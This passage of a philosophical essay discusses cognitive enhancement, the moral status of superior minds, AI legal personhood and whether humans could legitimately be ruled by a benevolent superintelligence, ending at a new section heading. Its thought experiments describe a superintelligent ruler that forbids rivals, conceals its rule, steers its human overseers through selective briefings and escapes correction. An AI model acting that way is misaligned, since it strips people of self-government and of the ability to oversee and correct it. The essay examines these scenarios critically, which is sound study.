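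The first premise is true only in a limited form. English law, for example, judges capacity one decision at a time under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person who can't manage investments may still choose where to live, and nobody may treat an adult as incapable merely for making an unwise choice. In 2006 Parliament abolished the common-law rule that made voting depend on mental capacity. So a person who can't do one task safely need not lose their liberty in general.

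The second premise is plausible, and it has large effects if the standard of competence moves with the majority. For example, a society might restrict everyone more than two standard deviations below the average of its enhanced majority. Without enhancement, the cutoff would be an IQ of 70.

| Average gain of the enhanced majority | New cut-off | Share of unenhanced people below it |
|---|---|---|
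| None | 70 | 2% |
| 7 points | 77 | 6% |
| 15 points | 85 | 16% |
| 30 points | 100 | 50% |
| 45 points | 115 | 84% |

Courts don't decide capacity by IQ alone, so the table only illustrates how quickly a relative standard could reach ordinary people.

The fourth premise is doubtful because life doesn't have to become more demanding as the people who shape it become more able. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies need more and more cognitive capacity to manage complex processes. But most people only use what those processes produce. Engineers have made cars far more complicated and also easier to drive. Enhanced designers could do the same for banking or medicine, if unenhanced customers were numerous or rich enough to be worth designing for.

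### A contract and a ballot for the enhanced

The third premise is a moral claim, and an example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose enhanced people adopt a standard tenancy contract with 4,000 conditional clauses, which they can read and compare in a minute. An unenhanced tenant signs one, misses a condition and loses her home. The state could forbid her to sign contracts without a guardian. It could also protect her while leaving her free to sign for herself, by requiring landlords to offer a short version with fair default terms, giving tenants a week to withdraw, or paying for an adviser with a legal duty to act for the tenant.

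Of these remedies, only appointing a guardian takes away one of her liberties, and societies today rarely do that to people of normal ability. Hardly anyone understands every term of a mortgage, for example, but governments respond mainly by restricting lenders, and borrowers keep the right to borrow. If the enhanced majority created the danger by changing the contracts, it has an even stronger duty to try such remedies first.

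Wikler could reply that present majorities have done much the same to people with intellectual disabilities, and that few people consider cities unjust for it. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that the majority owes nothing, and it may show that cities owe their intellectually disabled residents more help than they give. If help becomes impossible or extremely expensive, a restriction may be the best remaining choice, but that conclusion is much narrower than Wikler's.

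Voting raises a different problem, because someone who votes badly mostly harms other people. Imagine a ballot with 40 yes-or-no questions, in which the effect of each answer depends on all the others. Voters could answer it in about a trillion ways. Enhanced voters can find the answers that serve their aims, while unenhanced voters can only guess. The enhanced could then defend taking the vote away from the unenhanced as self-protection.

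Voters today rarely read the budgets they help to decide. They choose parties whose aims they share, and the parties work out the details. Unenhanced voters could likewise choose goals or delegates. They would keep some power if they could find honest delegates and remove bad ones. Without the vote, they would have no peaceful way to make the majority listen when it misjudged their interests.

Unenhanced people could also keep the vote but lose most of its value. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that most people think adults may set up political institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand and that exclude children. "Superenhanced" beings might similarly have the right to introduce forms of cooperation too complex for ordinary humans. Unenhanced citizens could then go on voting, with no right repealed, in institutions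 that no longer decided much.

Children are a weak comparison because their exclusion from the vote is temporary. Everyone spends about the same number of years as a child, so the rule treats people equally over a lifetime, whereas an unenhanced adult might never qualify. Cognitively disabled adults are a closer comparison, and the ballot case suggests that they too should have a way to take part wherever feasible.

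Douglas doesn't think the risk of exclusion obviously justifies opposing enhancement. Enhanced people might lower prices, speed up science and help with pandemics, to everyone's benefit. Enhancement could even restore lost opportunities. He imagines a government that tries to compensate adults whom an earlier racist government had excluded from school. Lessons work only with a drug that improves learning, so a blanket ban on enhancement would prevent that remedy.

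### A fixed minimum

The most direct reply to Wikler is that liberty requires a minimum level of ability that stays the same when other people become cleverer. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) uses classical liberalism to defend people of normal ability. Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but not each other. On this approach, an adult who can understand the main options, foresee the likely consequences and stick to a decision is competent, even if others can do these things much better.

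*Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that defining abnormal cognitive capacity as anything two standard deviations below average draws an arbitrary line. A minimum set just below the ability of most people alive today may look equally arbitrary, and people below it could reasonably suspect that those above it chose it for their own convenience.

One possible justification for a fixed minimum of ability depends on what each liberty is for, and it is stronger for personal liberties than for competitive activities. Freedom of religion is valuable to anyone who can hold a conviction and live by it, and other people's enhancement doesn't take away that ability. The same is true of choosing friends, a partner or a home. But the ability someone needs to trade complex financial products depends on how clever the other traders are.

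John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty in *On Liberty* (1859) by arguing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That has usually been true, but a superior mind that had observed someone for years might predict better than they could which job or marriage would make them happy. Liberty would then need some other basis, such as the value of running one's own life.

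The danger of abuse gives a more durable reason for a fixed minimum standard. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, and the officials who gave the tests had wide discretion over who passed. Enhanced people would also gain power by raising the standard, and unenhanced people would find it hard to check whether the higher standard was necessary. This reason gets stronger as the gap in ability widens. However, with a fixed minimum, some people would make serious mistakes that an honest guardian could have prevented.

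Wikler's argument could therefore justify limits on some specialised activities, much as governments require a licence to fly a plane, but it only weakly supports taking away people's vote or control over their personal lives.

### Whether any mind could count for more than a person

People who lost political standing could still have the same moral status as everyone else. Unenhanced humans would be much worse off if superior minds had a higher moral status, because it might then be right to put those minds' interests first.

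The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than personhood. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar) sets out his argument in order to oppose it. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can act on reasons, answer for its conduct and hold others to account. People who do this much better than others don't count for more. If technology improved a person's reasoning, Buchanan expects the result to be an enhanced person with the same status as before.

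On graded views of moral status, greater capacities can bring higher status. The simplest version makes status proportional to capacity, which would rank present humans by ability. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, says he knows of nobody who holds it. A more attractive version sets several thresholds, and everyone between the same two thresholds has equal status.

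Agar distinguishes strong from weak thresholds to show that this version is consistent. Above a strong threshold, no improvement makes a difference to status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but a large enough one might. A language school, for example, may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class above it. All present persons could be in the moral equivalent of the intermediate class, and their equality with one another doesn't show whether a higher class exists.

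Agar then argues that there probably is one.

1. Moral status depends on mental capacities such as practical reasoning.
2. These capacities can improve without limit, as mathematical ability can.
3. The range of capacities known so far already contains three statuses: that of rocks, which is zero, that of sentient animals such as sheep, and that of persons.
4. The range above present humans is vast.
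5. It therefore probably contains at least one status higher than that of persons.

Beings with this status would be "post-persons". Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for it. Agar replies that we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the required form of reasoning could carry it out, at least clumsily, and would therefore already qualify. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which people don't really understand unless they can reproduce the main steps of the proof. He concludes that ordinary people should defer to sincere minds that reason better, just as he accepts mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

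Agar calls the argument moderately strong. He compares it to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, whereas he extrapolates from three statuses. But three examples are still very few, and each higher status depends on a different kind of property. A sheep counts for more than a rock because it can feel, and on the view Agar assumes, a person counts for more than a sheep because a person can reason. A fourth status would seem to need another new kind of property, and better reasoning may not be one. Some series also end. The law distinguishes infants, children and adults, but this is no evidence for a fourth stage with more rights than adults have.

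Deferring to superior minds is also risky because they would gain a great deal if everyone agreed that they counted for more, unlike mathematicians, who gain nothing when a student accepts that 0.999… equals 1. Agar requires the superior minds to be sincere, but sincere people often hold moral views that happen to benefit them. McMahan has the same suspicion about ordinary humans, and thinks it "too congenial to be true" that the highest threshold for moral status should lie just below people like us.

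### McMahan's supra-persons

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed those of humans by more than humans' exceed those of the highest animals. To explain how they could have a higher moral status, he starts from the claim that persons are inviolable, so nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. He thinks few people believe this without exception, since most would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a very large number of others from murder. Sacrificing a person is therefore very hard to justify but not impossible, and sacrificing a supra-person could be even harder to justify.

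Suppose that killing one person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 other people. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would be enough. It might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans to justify killing one supra-person. On these numbers, a supra-person counts for about 5% to 11% more than a human when being saved, and 10% to 100% more when being killed to save others. Most people see a much larger difference between a human and a mouse.

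His example mixes status with welfare, because he also assumes that supra-persons live much longer and can have much better lives. Death would then deprive them of more even if they had the same status as humans. A better test would compare a human and a supra-person who each have 40 equally good years left. People who still give the supra-person priority believe it has a higher status, while those who would now toss a coin between the two were probably responding to the difference in welfare.

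McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that strengthening the abilities people already have wouldn't raise their moral status. But enhancement might produce new abilities, just as self-consciousness arose from simpler animal capacities. He suggests supra-persons might have a stronger kind of free will than humans have. They might also experience another being's thoughts and feelings directly while still reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than humans, who rely on empathy. He admits these speculations prove nothing.

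He also raises a problem for people who believe in equality. Some humans have cognitive capacities no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals, yet most people think these humans have the same moral status as everyone else. If they do, even an enormous difference in ability needn't produce a difference in status, and unenhanced humans could claim equality with supra-persons for the same reason. But believers in equality must then explain why humans count for more than animals without appealing to ability. The obvious explanation is membership of the human species, which McMahan rejects, and supra-persons might belong to another species anyway.

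Greater ability might not raise moral status. According to *Weak transhumanism*, J. Gray argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could lower it. By contrast, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases status on respect for persons must accept a higher threshold for the radically enhanced. Buchanan's argument avoids this conclusion if respect depends on whether someone can take part in mutual accountability at all. An unenhanced person can still take part if they can ask a superior mind to justify its conduct and understand at least part of the answer.

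### Whether higher status would permit sacrifice

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat "mere persons", his term for ordinary humans, exactly as their status deserves. The danger is that, even without cruelty, this treatment could include killing them.

Agar distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which a sacrifice prevents a great harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it produces a great benefit. Among persons, an emergency can sometimes justify a sacrifice, but an opportunity can't. Scientists may not perform lethal experiments on an unwilling person, however useful the results. They do perform such experiments on monkeys, and he considers this permissible when it leads to treatments for serious human diseases.

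Persons may be protected from being sacrificed to benefit others because they can reason, in which case they would keep this protection whoever else existed. Another possible reason is that nobody involved has a higher status, and then persons would lose the protection once post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how people already sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys. By the same logic, post-persons could use humans in medical research, and humans would be especially useful because post-persons would be descended from them.

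Agar thinks compensation is unlikely. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help to cure Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey before its human patients. He argues that nobody has a duty to create post-persons. If people create them anyway, those left with lower moral status can complain about the decision that made sacrifices justified, though not about the sacrifices themselves. Agar admits that all this is uncertain, but he compares it to climate change, where a moderate probability of terrible consequences is reason enough to act.

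The weakest part of his argument is the evidence from animals. McMahan, for example, considers the pleasure of eating meat far too trivial to justify the suffering it causes. If people treat animals wrongly, their behaviour is evidence of what the powerful do, but little evidence of what higher status permits. Unlike monkeys, humans can also understand an experiment, refuse to take part and demand a reason, and the arrival of a superior mind wouldn't change that. This difference supports the explanation on which persons keep their protection.

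Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. McMahan's figures would fit that suggestion. Agar replied that thresholds usually mark large differences, such as the one between introductory and intermediate classes at a language school. But a school decides how different its classes are, so the example can't show how large a difference in moral status would be.

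Douglas (2013), in *The harms of status enhancement could be compensated or outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but denies that it would be wrong to create them. He suggests that the harm to humans might be compensated by benefits to those who suffer it, or outweighed by benefits to others. Unlike monkeys, humans could set terms before creating post-persons, for example by requiring that any new medicine be available to everybody. Those terms would protect humans only if post-persons later honoured them.

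Douglas argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) that enhancing some people's moral status could leave ordinary humans less protected against sacrifice without making the overall distribution of protection worse. Suppose 100 people each have 10 units of protection. If 50 of them become post-persons with 12 units and the other 50 fall to 9, the average rises from 10 to 10.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight the worst-off should get. The 50 people who lost protection could still object that they gained nothing from the higher average.

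*Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, a commentary printed alongside Douglas's, offers another reason for hope. If post-persons were much more moral than humans, they would not exploit anyone, and they would presumably understand how much people value self-determination. This doesn't fully answer Agar, who thinks that some sacrifices would be neither exploitative nor wrong. But even if morality permitted a sacrifice, post-persons could decline to make it, though humans would then be relying on their generosity.

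### Greater welfare without higher status

Superior minds could have stronger claims to resources even if everyone had the same moral status. The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends a view on which all sentient beings have equal status but some have more or stronger interests. Douglas explains that this view still allows that one should normally save a human before a dog, because the human has more to lose. An artificial mind might in turn have more to lose than a human.

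In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, from a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than a human. An artificial mind might be a super-beneficiary because it runs very fast, needs little energy or can feel much more intense pleasure.

Suppose a planner wants to maximise welfare, weighted by status. The planner gives priority to the mind with the highest s × w, where s is the mind's status weight and w is the welfare it gets from one unit of resources. The numbers below are invented.

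| Mind | Status weight (s) | Welfare per unit (w) | Priority (s × w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Super-beneficiary | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Super-patient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The super-beneficiary would get everything, even though its moral status is no higher than a human's. This is a version of the "utility monster", Robert Nozick's 1974 objection to utilitarianism. People who accept individual rights can resist this conclusion more easily. Someone who enjoys life twice as much as other people may have a claim to a larger share of public money, but has no right to take their homes or organs. Greater welfare therefore threatens humans mainly under moral theories that let total benefits override individual rights, while a higher moral status might weaken the rights themselves.

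Shulman and Bostrom suggest that compromise could require little sacrifice. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing. Humans could still be very rich if the economy had grown enormously. But 0.01% would equal today's world output only once the economy was 10,000 times larger, which would take about 97 years at 10% annual growth. In the meantime, humans would need a much bigger share to match today's output.

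People could also avoid these claims by not creating super-beneficiaries. Agar's point that nobody has to create very needy beings applies here too, whether or not post-persons are possible. A utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy beings would disagree.

All of this assumes that artificial minds can have welfare. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, concludes that present systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, though some theories of mind allow for it. She also cites surveys in which many people believed that AI systems might already be conscious in some form. People could therefore make political demands on behalf of machines well before there is good evidence that machines can benefit.

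### Legal personality for superintelligent systems

Law can give an artificial mind rights without settling whether it feels anything. A legal person is any entity that can hold legal rights and duties. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental grounds for recognising one, where recognition is useful, as with companies, from inherent grounds, where the entity deserves recognition for its own sake, as with humans. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and for now none should.

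Chesterman's main worry about the instrumental ground is that companies would use it to escape blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an accident victim to claim compensation from the car, which would own nothing. On the inherent ground, he sees no evidence yet that any AI system is conscious. He warns against treating convincing conversation as evidence of an inner life, and against casually comparing machines to enslaved people.

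A superintelligence might change the answer, and he describes four ways for states to prepare. They could reserve legal personality for humans and human institutions. They could ban self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let machines act as agents for people in limited fields, such as trade or logistics, while people remained liable. Or they could negotiate an international charter, so that no country disrupted the others by granting or denying recognition on its own.

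Limited agency seems safest while humans still control the machines, because it keeps a responsible person behind each action. But it would be unjust to a machine that turned out to be conscious and had interests of its own. A state could then protect the machine from cruelty without giving it every right a citizen has, and would need to be especially careful about the right to vote. One vote per mind is fair among humans partly because nobody can quickly create adult voters. If an artificial mind could make a million copies of itself before an election, and each copy had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would win.

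All four approaches also depend on enforcement. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience, and a superintelligence might evade or manipulate anyone who tried to enforce them. The question may then eventually be whether superintelligences "will recognize us", he writes.

New York courts set a worrying precedent when they refused to treat two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as legal persons. Campaigners had sought the animals' release, but the courts reasoned that rights come with duties towards others. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no such duties but are still persons. If superior minds wrote the law and applied the courts' test, humans might fail it because they couldn't understand the duties that the new society required. Their legal personhood would then depend on whether the judges accepted the critics'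 reply.

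## Whether humans could accept being ruled or cared for by superior minds

Superior minds might respect everyone's personal rights and still leave humans with no say in the largest decisions. Suppose, in a mild version of Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, that a superintelligence has ended poverty and disease. People may follow any religion, raise families and run their towns as they like. The superintelligence decides everything larger, such as how to use the Earth's resources and which technologies to allow, and it stops anyone from building a mind that could rival it. Most adults approved this arrangement in a referendum, but there hasn't been another. Everybody receives the same comfortable income, while the superintelligence uses most of the world's output for its own projects.

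### Five tests

The ruler is assumed to pass the welfare test, which requires that people's lives go better for them than they would under the best government humans could realistically run. The test comes from the instrumentalist view of political authority, in which institutions are judged by their results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the strongest defence of government by AI.

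The test of non-domination comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere more or less at will in a person's choices. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. An arrangement passes the test if everyone's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, are secure enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

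Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a slave imagined by the Romans, whose master was so kind and gullible that the slave could do almost anything. The slave was still unfree because he acted only with his master's permission. Pettit's other example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing, according to Prospect's *Just freedom*, but he has the power to. A superior mind that ruled humans would have the same power over everyone. People could worship and travel freely, but nothing would protect them if the ruler changed its mind, so by Pettit's standard they would be unfree.

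The consent test goes back to John Locke, who argued in 1689 that nobody can be subject to political power without their own consent, and that parents can't bind their children by a promise. Since no government could get everyone's consent, the ruler passes the test here if most adults in each generation approve it in a free and informed vote, and if a refusal would take effect. The referendum meets this standard for the first generation at most. If everyone lives to 80 and every age group is the same size, half of all adults 31 years later will have been too young to vote in the referendum or not yet born. After 62 years, all of them will. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years, by which time he calculated that most of the adults alive at its start would be dead. In a world without disease, the founders might live long enough to outvote their descendants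 for centuries, so each generation would need a separate vote.

The test of a fair share uses John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which allows unequal shares only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The ruler passes if no other workable division would give the worst-off people more. Giving people even a tiny share of a vastly larger economy could end poverty, but the ruler would still fail if it kept more than it needed to sustain that share. But Rawls was writing about people, and artificial minds that could benefit from resources might have claims of their own.

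Reversibility, one of Rost's own criteria, draws on research into keeping AI systems open to correction. The ruler would pass if identifiable human institutions could correct, suspend or dissolve the arrangement without needing abilities greater than their own. A switch that only another superintelligence could reach wouldn't count. The ruler fails because there is no procedure for removing it and no rival that could force it out.

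### Where the tests disagree

Someone who cared only about welfare would accept rule by a superior mind if people lived well under it, but Pettit would still object. Rawls would have objected too, even if the ruler shared everything fairly, because he gave equal basic liberties, including the right to vote, priority over economic gains. In his view, a larger income couldn't make up for the loss of self-government.

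People can also consent to being dominated. In the Persuasion interview, Pettit rejects the idea that signing a contract one or five years ago makes everything that happens under it acceptable. The same reasoning applies to a referendum, because voting for a master doesn't remove the master's power over the voters. Most legal systems refuse to enforce a slavery contract, and John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up for good. Both positions count against the objection, which a defender of consent could raise, that free people may choose a master if they like.

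If voters could remove a ruler every twenty years, the arrangement would be reversible, but the ruler could dominate them in between. A machine that nobody could undo, but whose only power was to destroy rival superintelligences, would dominate people very little, because it couldn't interfere at will in anything else.

### Exit, a veto and hidden rule

Each row of the table after the first changes one feature of the original case.

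| Version | Welfare | Non-domination | Consent | Fair share | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Pass | Fail | First generation only | Fail | Fail |
| Anyone may leave | Pass | Fail | Closer to a pass, if there is a decent place to go | Fail | Fail |
| Humans can veto any new decision | Probably pass | Pass, if the veto works | Stronger, but nobody can withdraw | Could pass | Partial |
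| The ruler is hidden | Depends on what welfare is | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Pettit describes three powers by which a state can dominate its citizens: the power to stop them from leaving, to treat similar people differently, and to choose the laws regardless of what they think. A right of exit removes only the first. But it does make consent more plausible, since a person who could easily leave but stays has arguably accepted the terms. David Hume mocked the weak version of this idea in 1748, comparing it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

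For the right to leave to mean much, the ruler would have to give up somewhere habitable, perhaps a continent, where people governed themselves. But because the ruler would still forbid rivals, it would have to inspect the emigrants' laboratories and keep the power to intervene, so no one could leave its rule completely.

An elected assembly that could veto any new decision would change more of the verdicts. Pettit thinks citizens can escape domination by a state if they share equally in controlling it. If a decision went against someone, such as one to build a prison near their home, they could then put it down to bad luck rather than the authorities' ill will. The assembly could also block the ruler's own projects until people got a larger share. But it couldn't undo earlier decisions, and it might lower welfare by blocking a cure it had misunderstood.

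All this assumes that the assembly understands what it is voting on. Rost points out that an ordinary institution can fail one check and still pass others. For example, a central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question and replace its governors. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge it independently, so the checks weaken together. If the ruler wrote the assembly's briefings, it could steer most votes by choosing what to leave out. Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, so a veto that depended on misleading briefings would not end the domination.

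The ruler would also have to obey the veto. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), imagined a despot who allowed a free press and elected councils but kept the final authority. Mill expected the public to oppose him sooner or later. If the despot gave way, he would become a constitutional king, and if he refused, Mill expected the people to win. A superintelligence might have no reason to fear such a struggle. People would need some physical control over its machines to enforce the veto, and Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated a constraint that would work at that level of ability.

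In the last version, the ruler conceals itself and people believe their own parliaments govern. They lose nothing if welfare consists only of how life feels, but if it includes getting what they want, many lose something important without knowing it. Pettit says that people can be dominated without being aware of it, though whoever dominates them must be aware of having that power. Even the first generation cannot consent to this arrangement, because they don't know about it.

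The philosopher Niko Kolodny would judge hidden rule differently. He thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy. In Pettit's summary, subordination exists only between natural persons who recognize the difference in power. A hidden ruler would therefore subordinate nobody, and an open one might not either, because it isn't a natural person. Many people might find it less humiliating to obey a machine than a king, but the humiliation would return if a few executives controlled the machine. Kolodny also grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable even without a superior person.

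### The case for accepting the ruler

The best argument for accepting the ruler starts from how people live now.

1. People already defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow.
2. Humans have often governed themselves badly.
3. Most individuals have almost no control over large decisions anyway.
4. Rule by a benevolent superintelligence would therefore cost most people little and benefit them greatly.

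The first premise is true, but people usually defer to experts whose results they can check. Voters can't follow a central bank's models, but they can see whether prices are rising. Rost cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand an authority's reasoning to tell whether it meets this standard, but they do need to be able to judge its record. A superintelligence could shape both the results and the statistics that describe them. This would be a serious problem for judging something like social trust, and a smaller one for something as easy to observe as whether children still die of malaria.

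Even a proven expert isn't automatically entitled to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but didn't let it determine sentences. A superintelligence's expertise is therefore a reason to take its advice, and perhaps to let it run services with results that anyone can check, but not to let it make the final decisions.

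The second premise is also true, since elected governments have started disastrous wars and kept millions of people enslaved. Human despots have a worse record, but that only shows that good ones are hard to find, and this ruler is assumed to be good. Mill assumed a good despot too, for the sake of argument, but objected that people who have no part in public decisions stop thinking about them and stop caring about their country. He even considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because it leaves people too passive to resist the next ruler. His evidence was a single case, the Romans' submission to Tiberius after the mild rule of Augustus. Still, his worry bears on whether humans could take power back. If nobody had run a government for three generations, a legal right to do so again might be of little use.

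Mill accepted temporary dictatorship to remove obstacles to freedom. Rome appointed dictators for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Bad self-government may justify such emergency rule, provided people can enforce the end date. But Mill is hard to rely on in defending self-government, because he worked for the East India Company for most of his life and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. A superintelligence could put all of humanity in that category, unless everyone above a fixed minimum of competence kept the right to self-government.

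The third premise can be put in numbers. If a million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, one more voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of breaking a tie. Real elections are rarely that close, so the chance is usually much smaller. But together, voters can dismiss a government. Similarly, workers who each have little influence over a large employer may have a lot if they all join a union. Under the ruler, each person would lose only a tiny amount of their own influence, but they would also lose the protection that everyone else's combined influence gives them.

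People who live under human dictators don't have that protection now. They would gain more and lose less than citizens of a working democracy, so they could reasonably accept the ruler sooner. They would still give something up, because human dictators die and revolts against them sometimes succeed.

The conclusion is therefore most persuasive for people who are poor and already powerless, and it supports temporary or limited rule better than permanent rule. Rost examines a limited version, in which a superintelligence has one defined task, human institutions can override it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Even this version fails four of Rost's six criteria for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of these failures by keeping the mandate from expanding and keeping society working if the system fails. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory, because it is unclear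 how people could accept reasons they can't understand, or how they could avoid domination by something permanently more capable. This standard is strict, since Rost requires the system to meet every criterion and admits that existing institutions don't fully do so. Several superintelligences that checked one another might do better, but the ruler's ban on rivals would prevent this.

### What ants could ask of humans

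Even if humans could set the ruler's instructions in advance, they would still have to know what to ask for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which supposes that ants had been able to make humans serve their interests. He assumes that the humans follow their instructions faithfully. In seven short memoirs, humans describe the results, and in several a fungus is killing the ants.

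| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and the colonies collapse |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study freely, but act only as before | They identify the fungus and do nothing about it |
| Only give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
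| Act on what they learn, but only in ways the ants recognise | They lead sick ants away but may not make an antifungal drug |
| Leave the ant hill unchanged and otherwise act freely | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants, who never leave the Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council sends some ants through space at nearly the speed of light, after much disagreement |

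Several of these arrangements resemble protections that people might want from a superintelligence. It could serve only as an adviser, or take only actions its subjects understand. Either rule would prevent some abuses but also forbid many of the greatest benefits. Protecting a way of life permanently would keep people safe but stop them from changing their minds about it.

Acting on what people would want if they fully understood replaces their consent with somebody else's guess, even though it sounds like the most generous approach. Conitzer doubts that the guess could be correct, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

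Humans are in a better position than ants because they can refuse. A patient may not understand an operation, but she knows what it means to say no to it. People could similarly demand, in their own terms, that the ruler kill nobody, change nobody's body or mind without permission, and leave certain places alone, and they could often check whether it had complied. They could also choose to accept an unexplained cure, which would avoid some of the losses in the ants' case. The remaining danger is a harm like the anteater farms, one so far outside human concepts that nobody would have thought to forbid it.

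Conitzer considers whether the gap between a superintelligence and humans might be much smaller than the one between humans and ants. A superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still make useful judgements, with effort and help. He is sceptical, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

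He also suggests that people might feel safer with a superintelligence if objective moral truths exist, since it would probably be better than humans at discovering them. But he admits that these truths might be unwelcome. For example, it might turn out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

### Purpose when nothing needs human effort

A ruler could pass all five tests and still leave people with nothing useful to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort. It goes well beyond the end of paid work, since tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and changes to the brain could replace study. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares daily necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft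 parts together. People get up, train, learn and save because they have to, and he asks what would give their lives a shape if they didn't.

He is optimistic that life could still be very good, with far more pleasure than people feel today and a deeper appreciation of beauty and truth. People could also create what he calls artificial purpose by setting themselves goals and limiting how they may reach them, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Chess partly supports him, because people still play it and admire human champions nearly three decades after a machine beat the best human player. But chess players live in a world where other things still need doing, so it is harder to say whether games could fill a whole life.

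Esteem would remain scarce no matter how rich everyone became. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. People could compete in many different fields, so that more of them were good at something their friends admired, but they couldn't all come first.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another. Immense pleasure might make up for a loss of meaning, but nobody can tell without knowing how much each is worth. Hammerton also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant couldn't do that. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for meaning, and offers a theory of meaning along these lines,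 but Hammerton finds that he doesn't systematically defend it against competing theories.

Some of Bostrom's own examples suggest that human effort would not be entirely redundant. The Independent describes his idea of "sociocultural entanglement", which includes making a gift by hand for someone you love. A machine could draw a better picture than a child can, but her father wants the one she drew. Only her effort could create something with that value, so it might satisfy even Metz. This source of purpose depends on people continuing to want things from one another, and it would shrink if they came to prefer artificial friends.

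Self-government is similar. A superintelligence might choose a better site for a town's school, but then the town wouldn't have made the choice itself. Unlike golfers, the townspeople would have to live with the result, so the decision would give them something real to argue about and work on. A ruler could preserve this kind of purpose by leaving people real decisions, including some they would get wrong. If it secretly corrected their mistakes, their decisions would no longer have real stakes, though they wouldn't know it.

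## Replacement of humanity by its successors

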